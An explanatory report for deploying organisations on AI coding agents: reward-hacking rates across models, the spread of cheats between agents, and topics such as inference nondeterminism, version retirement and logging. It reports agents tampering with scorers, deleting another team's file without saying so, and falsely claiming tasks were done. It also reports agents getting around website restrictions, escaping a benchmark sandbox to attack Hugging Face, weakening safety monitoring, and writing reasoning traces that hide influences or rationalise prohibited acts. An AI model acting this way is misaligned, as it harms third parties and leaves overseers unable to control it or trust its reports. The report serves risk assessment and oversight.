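Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company that runs many agents on one project should therefore hide rejected cheats from the other agents but keep them for its auditors.

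### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Customers can now compare how often models cheat, using a public tracker that the security firm Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

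| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences in score mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that frequent cheating is avoidable in current agents.

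Cheating rates may differ on a company's own work, since real tasks can offer more or fewer chances to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers can't train on them, and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Other researchers are trying to make cheating easier to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that a computer can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The UK AI Security Institute instead uses a language model to review what agents did. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

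AI agents that cheat on a test can cause harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Destroying data, stopping and admitting failure

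One of Gray Swan's scenarios tests failure handling as much as honesty. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Developers test for similar behaviour and publish some results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered agents that undo a person's edits because they didn't expect them. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model was rewarded for leaving them alone. It scored 0.75 out of 1 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. Newer models may do better, but a score of 0.75 would not justify giving an agent the power to delete a live database, as an agent did at PocketOS.

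OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that OpenAI gave models coding tasks they couldn't complete and checked whether they admitted it. GPT-5 was deceptive in about 17% of cases, compared with 47% for the older o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has a section on this subject, headed "Blocker Deception". In software work, a blocker is an obstacle that prevents someone from finishing a task.

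*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether agents stop at a restriction. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

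A coding agent constantly meets restrictions, such as a file it can't edit or a release that needs approval. The operator wants it to stop and ask each time, but training for task completion rewards continuing without asking unless the developer also rewards stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes earlier incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also describes improvements to containment and monitoring, made in response to those incidents rather than to a customer's assurance requirements.

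Users' reports suggest that these problems also occur outside laboratories. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 17.2% of which involve destructive actions. A language model classified the reports, and nobody verified the events. Neither this list nor Cyera's count of agent accidents can be used to calculate a failure rate.

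### Why the same prompt can give different programs

A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same program, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen*, the German testing consultancy trendig reports 30 different answers in 100 from GPT-4.1 mini, despite temperature zero and a fixed random seed.

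Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round results, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds 100.4 down both times, but gives 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4).

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many requests arrive. The processors split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so other customers' requests can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks highest, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

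Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. Generation is slower, though, because the processors can no longer split each sum in whichever way is fastest. In a separate test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported cutting the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%.

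Engineers developed deterministic inference mainly to improve training, which becomes less stable when the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different scores. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also lists testing and reliability in production as reasons, but not regulation. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* supports only single-turn tasks, so it does not cover coding agents that work over many turns.

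The fix works only if the rest of the system stays the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe how different graphics processors can produce different outputs from the same model, prompt and software. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, changing the number of processors that share a model can also alter its output. Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, also identifies the order of requests and the state of the server as causes.

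In *An age of experimentation*, Dullien (2026) points out that software teams are used to testing something once to see if it still behaves as it did last time. That habit still works for AI-written code, because the finished program doesn't change when the model does. An operator needs repeatable output more when a model reviews code, since the model should not miss a fault on Tuesday that it found on Monday. Repeatable output would also let an investigator rerun a recorded prompt and check that the named model produces the code in question.

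### Model versions and what to retest

Developers commonly offer a model under one name that always points to the newest version and others that identify fixed versions, often by date. A customer who needs stable behaviour should use a fixed version and record its name. But a coding agent also has tools, standing instructions and other software around the model, and any of these can change while the model stays the same. The Pentagon's record of models and versions might not show such a change.

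Developers eventually retire fixed model versions. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough for a website, but a plant that stops for maintenance once a year could lose the model before it can install and test the code the model wrote. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This could help a future investigation, but it doesn't give customers continued access.

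An update can change a model's behaviour a great deal. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a customer can't assume that every update will be an improvement, or that an agent that cheats less also writes better code for a particular controller.

After an update, a customer has to repeat at least the tests that justified using the old version. A bank might keep 200 past changes, with their specifications and hidden tests, and have both versions redo them. If the old version gets 190 right and the new one 192, the new one may have fixed eight old failures and introduced six new ones, so someone has to look at the six. The bank should also repeat its tests of what the agent does when it meets a restriction, and check that its standing instructions to the agent still have the intended effect.

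A set of 200 tasks is too small to reveal some serious changes. If the failure rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of failures would rise from four to eight, a difference that could easily occur by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 1,100 tasks for each version. Few customers have that many suitable tasks, so they would benefit if developers described what had changed between versions.

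Customers can avoid forced updates by using an open-weight model, but the four open-weight models Gray Swan tested cheated in at least 16.6% of runs. Customers who choose one for its stability may therefore need stronger checks on its work.

### Records of what an agent did and why

Some coding tools already help auditors identify an agent's work. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code names Claude as a co-author in the record of each change. GitHub's coding agent has its own identity, and if a project requires a review, the person who gave the agent a task can't approve the result. This rule provides some of the independence that EU banks need, though the Pentagon's instruction doesn't require it.

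Detailed logs are useful only if they are complete and someone reads them. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An operator should therefore keep its logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

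Government versions of AI products are the clearest example of developers responding to customers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which US agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. That June, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for agencies working on US national security, and said it had built them in response to those customers' feedback. A private deployment gives the customer more control over its data and logs, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

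The law has had more influence on what developers disclose about training. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Customers can learn about the data from this summary, but probably not whether the model was rewarded for passing tests it could see. That would be useful to know, because NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that unintended solutions don't earn high rewards.

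Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can keep this text, known as a reasoning trace, to help identify cheating. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit rationale in the traces of 72% of cheating episodes. A monitor that reads traces could catch many of those cases, but it would need other evidence for the remaining 28%.

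A reasoning trace is weaker evidence of why the model wrote a line of code. The model generates the trace in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it lists everything that influenced the result. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

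Training can also favour reasoning traces that justify a bad action. Baum argues that this can happen even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, because when a violation increases the reward, a model that rationalises committing it scores higher than one that decides against it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes traces in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out.

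### Training with compilers, analysers and proof checkers

Developers can also base training rewards on the results of conventional tools that check finished code. In *CodeRL* (2022), researchers at Salesforce gave a program −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. The model could learn from a nearly correct program because it scored higher than one that didn't compile.

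Compiler feedback can make a model much better at the narrow skill of writing code that compiles, though compiling is a low standard. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, combined this feedback with a step that selects programs likely to compile. Compared with an earlier model, the share of programs that compiled rose from 44% to 89% when completing code and from 70% to 96% when writing code from a description.

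A security analyser could supply a more useful reward, but a model can remove a warning by deleting the feature that caused it, so the reward also has to depend on functional tests. No leading developer seems to have published a figure for how much this kind of training improves security. The nearest evidence is *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, in which an analyser's feedback cleared many warnings but seldom improved results on an independent security test.

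A proof checker is much harder to fool. Google DeepMind trained its 2024 mathematics system, AlphaProof, by rewarding proofs that the Lean checker accepted. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean. For software, the reward is only as good as the specification, so the model shouldn't write its own specification.

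Customers' requirements may have had little influence on these methods, since developers want automatic rewards whether or not anyone asks for assurance. But others can also reproduce the tools' results. If developers published how often a model's code passed checkers kept out of its training, customers would have better evidence than another benchmark score.

### Frequent releases and customers who need a stable tool

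Customers who need a documented tool have to keep up with rapid releases. Gray Swan's list has three Gemini 4 models dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. Suppose a customer needs four months to test and document a model, and the developer retires it a year after release. The customer can use it for eight months, or for only two if the developer retires it after six.

After the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps such as delaying some models, pausing some training and releasing first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). They did this for safety, not to give customers time for paperwork. Releasing to partners first could let some operators start testing early, but it doesn't keep the old version available for longer.

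A developer could promise to support one version for several years, as makers of operating systems do, but it would have to keep computers running for an ageing product, and customers would miss improvements. A utility that had kept its agent on Claude Opus 5, for instance, would be using a model that cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. Security is also a reason to update, since attackers can keep looking for ways to manipulate an old model.

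How much a customer needs the model to stay the same depends on what the model does. A bank that fully checks every change can switch models every month without invalidating the evidence for programs it already runs. If the model replaces one of those checks, the bank needs a fixed version and has to repeat its measurements of the model after each update.
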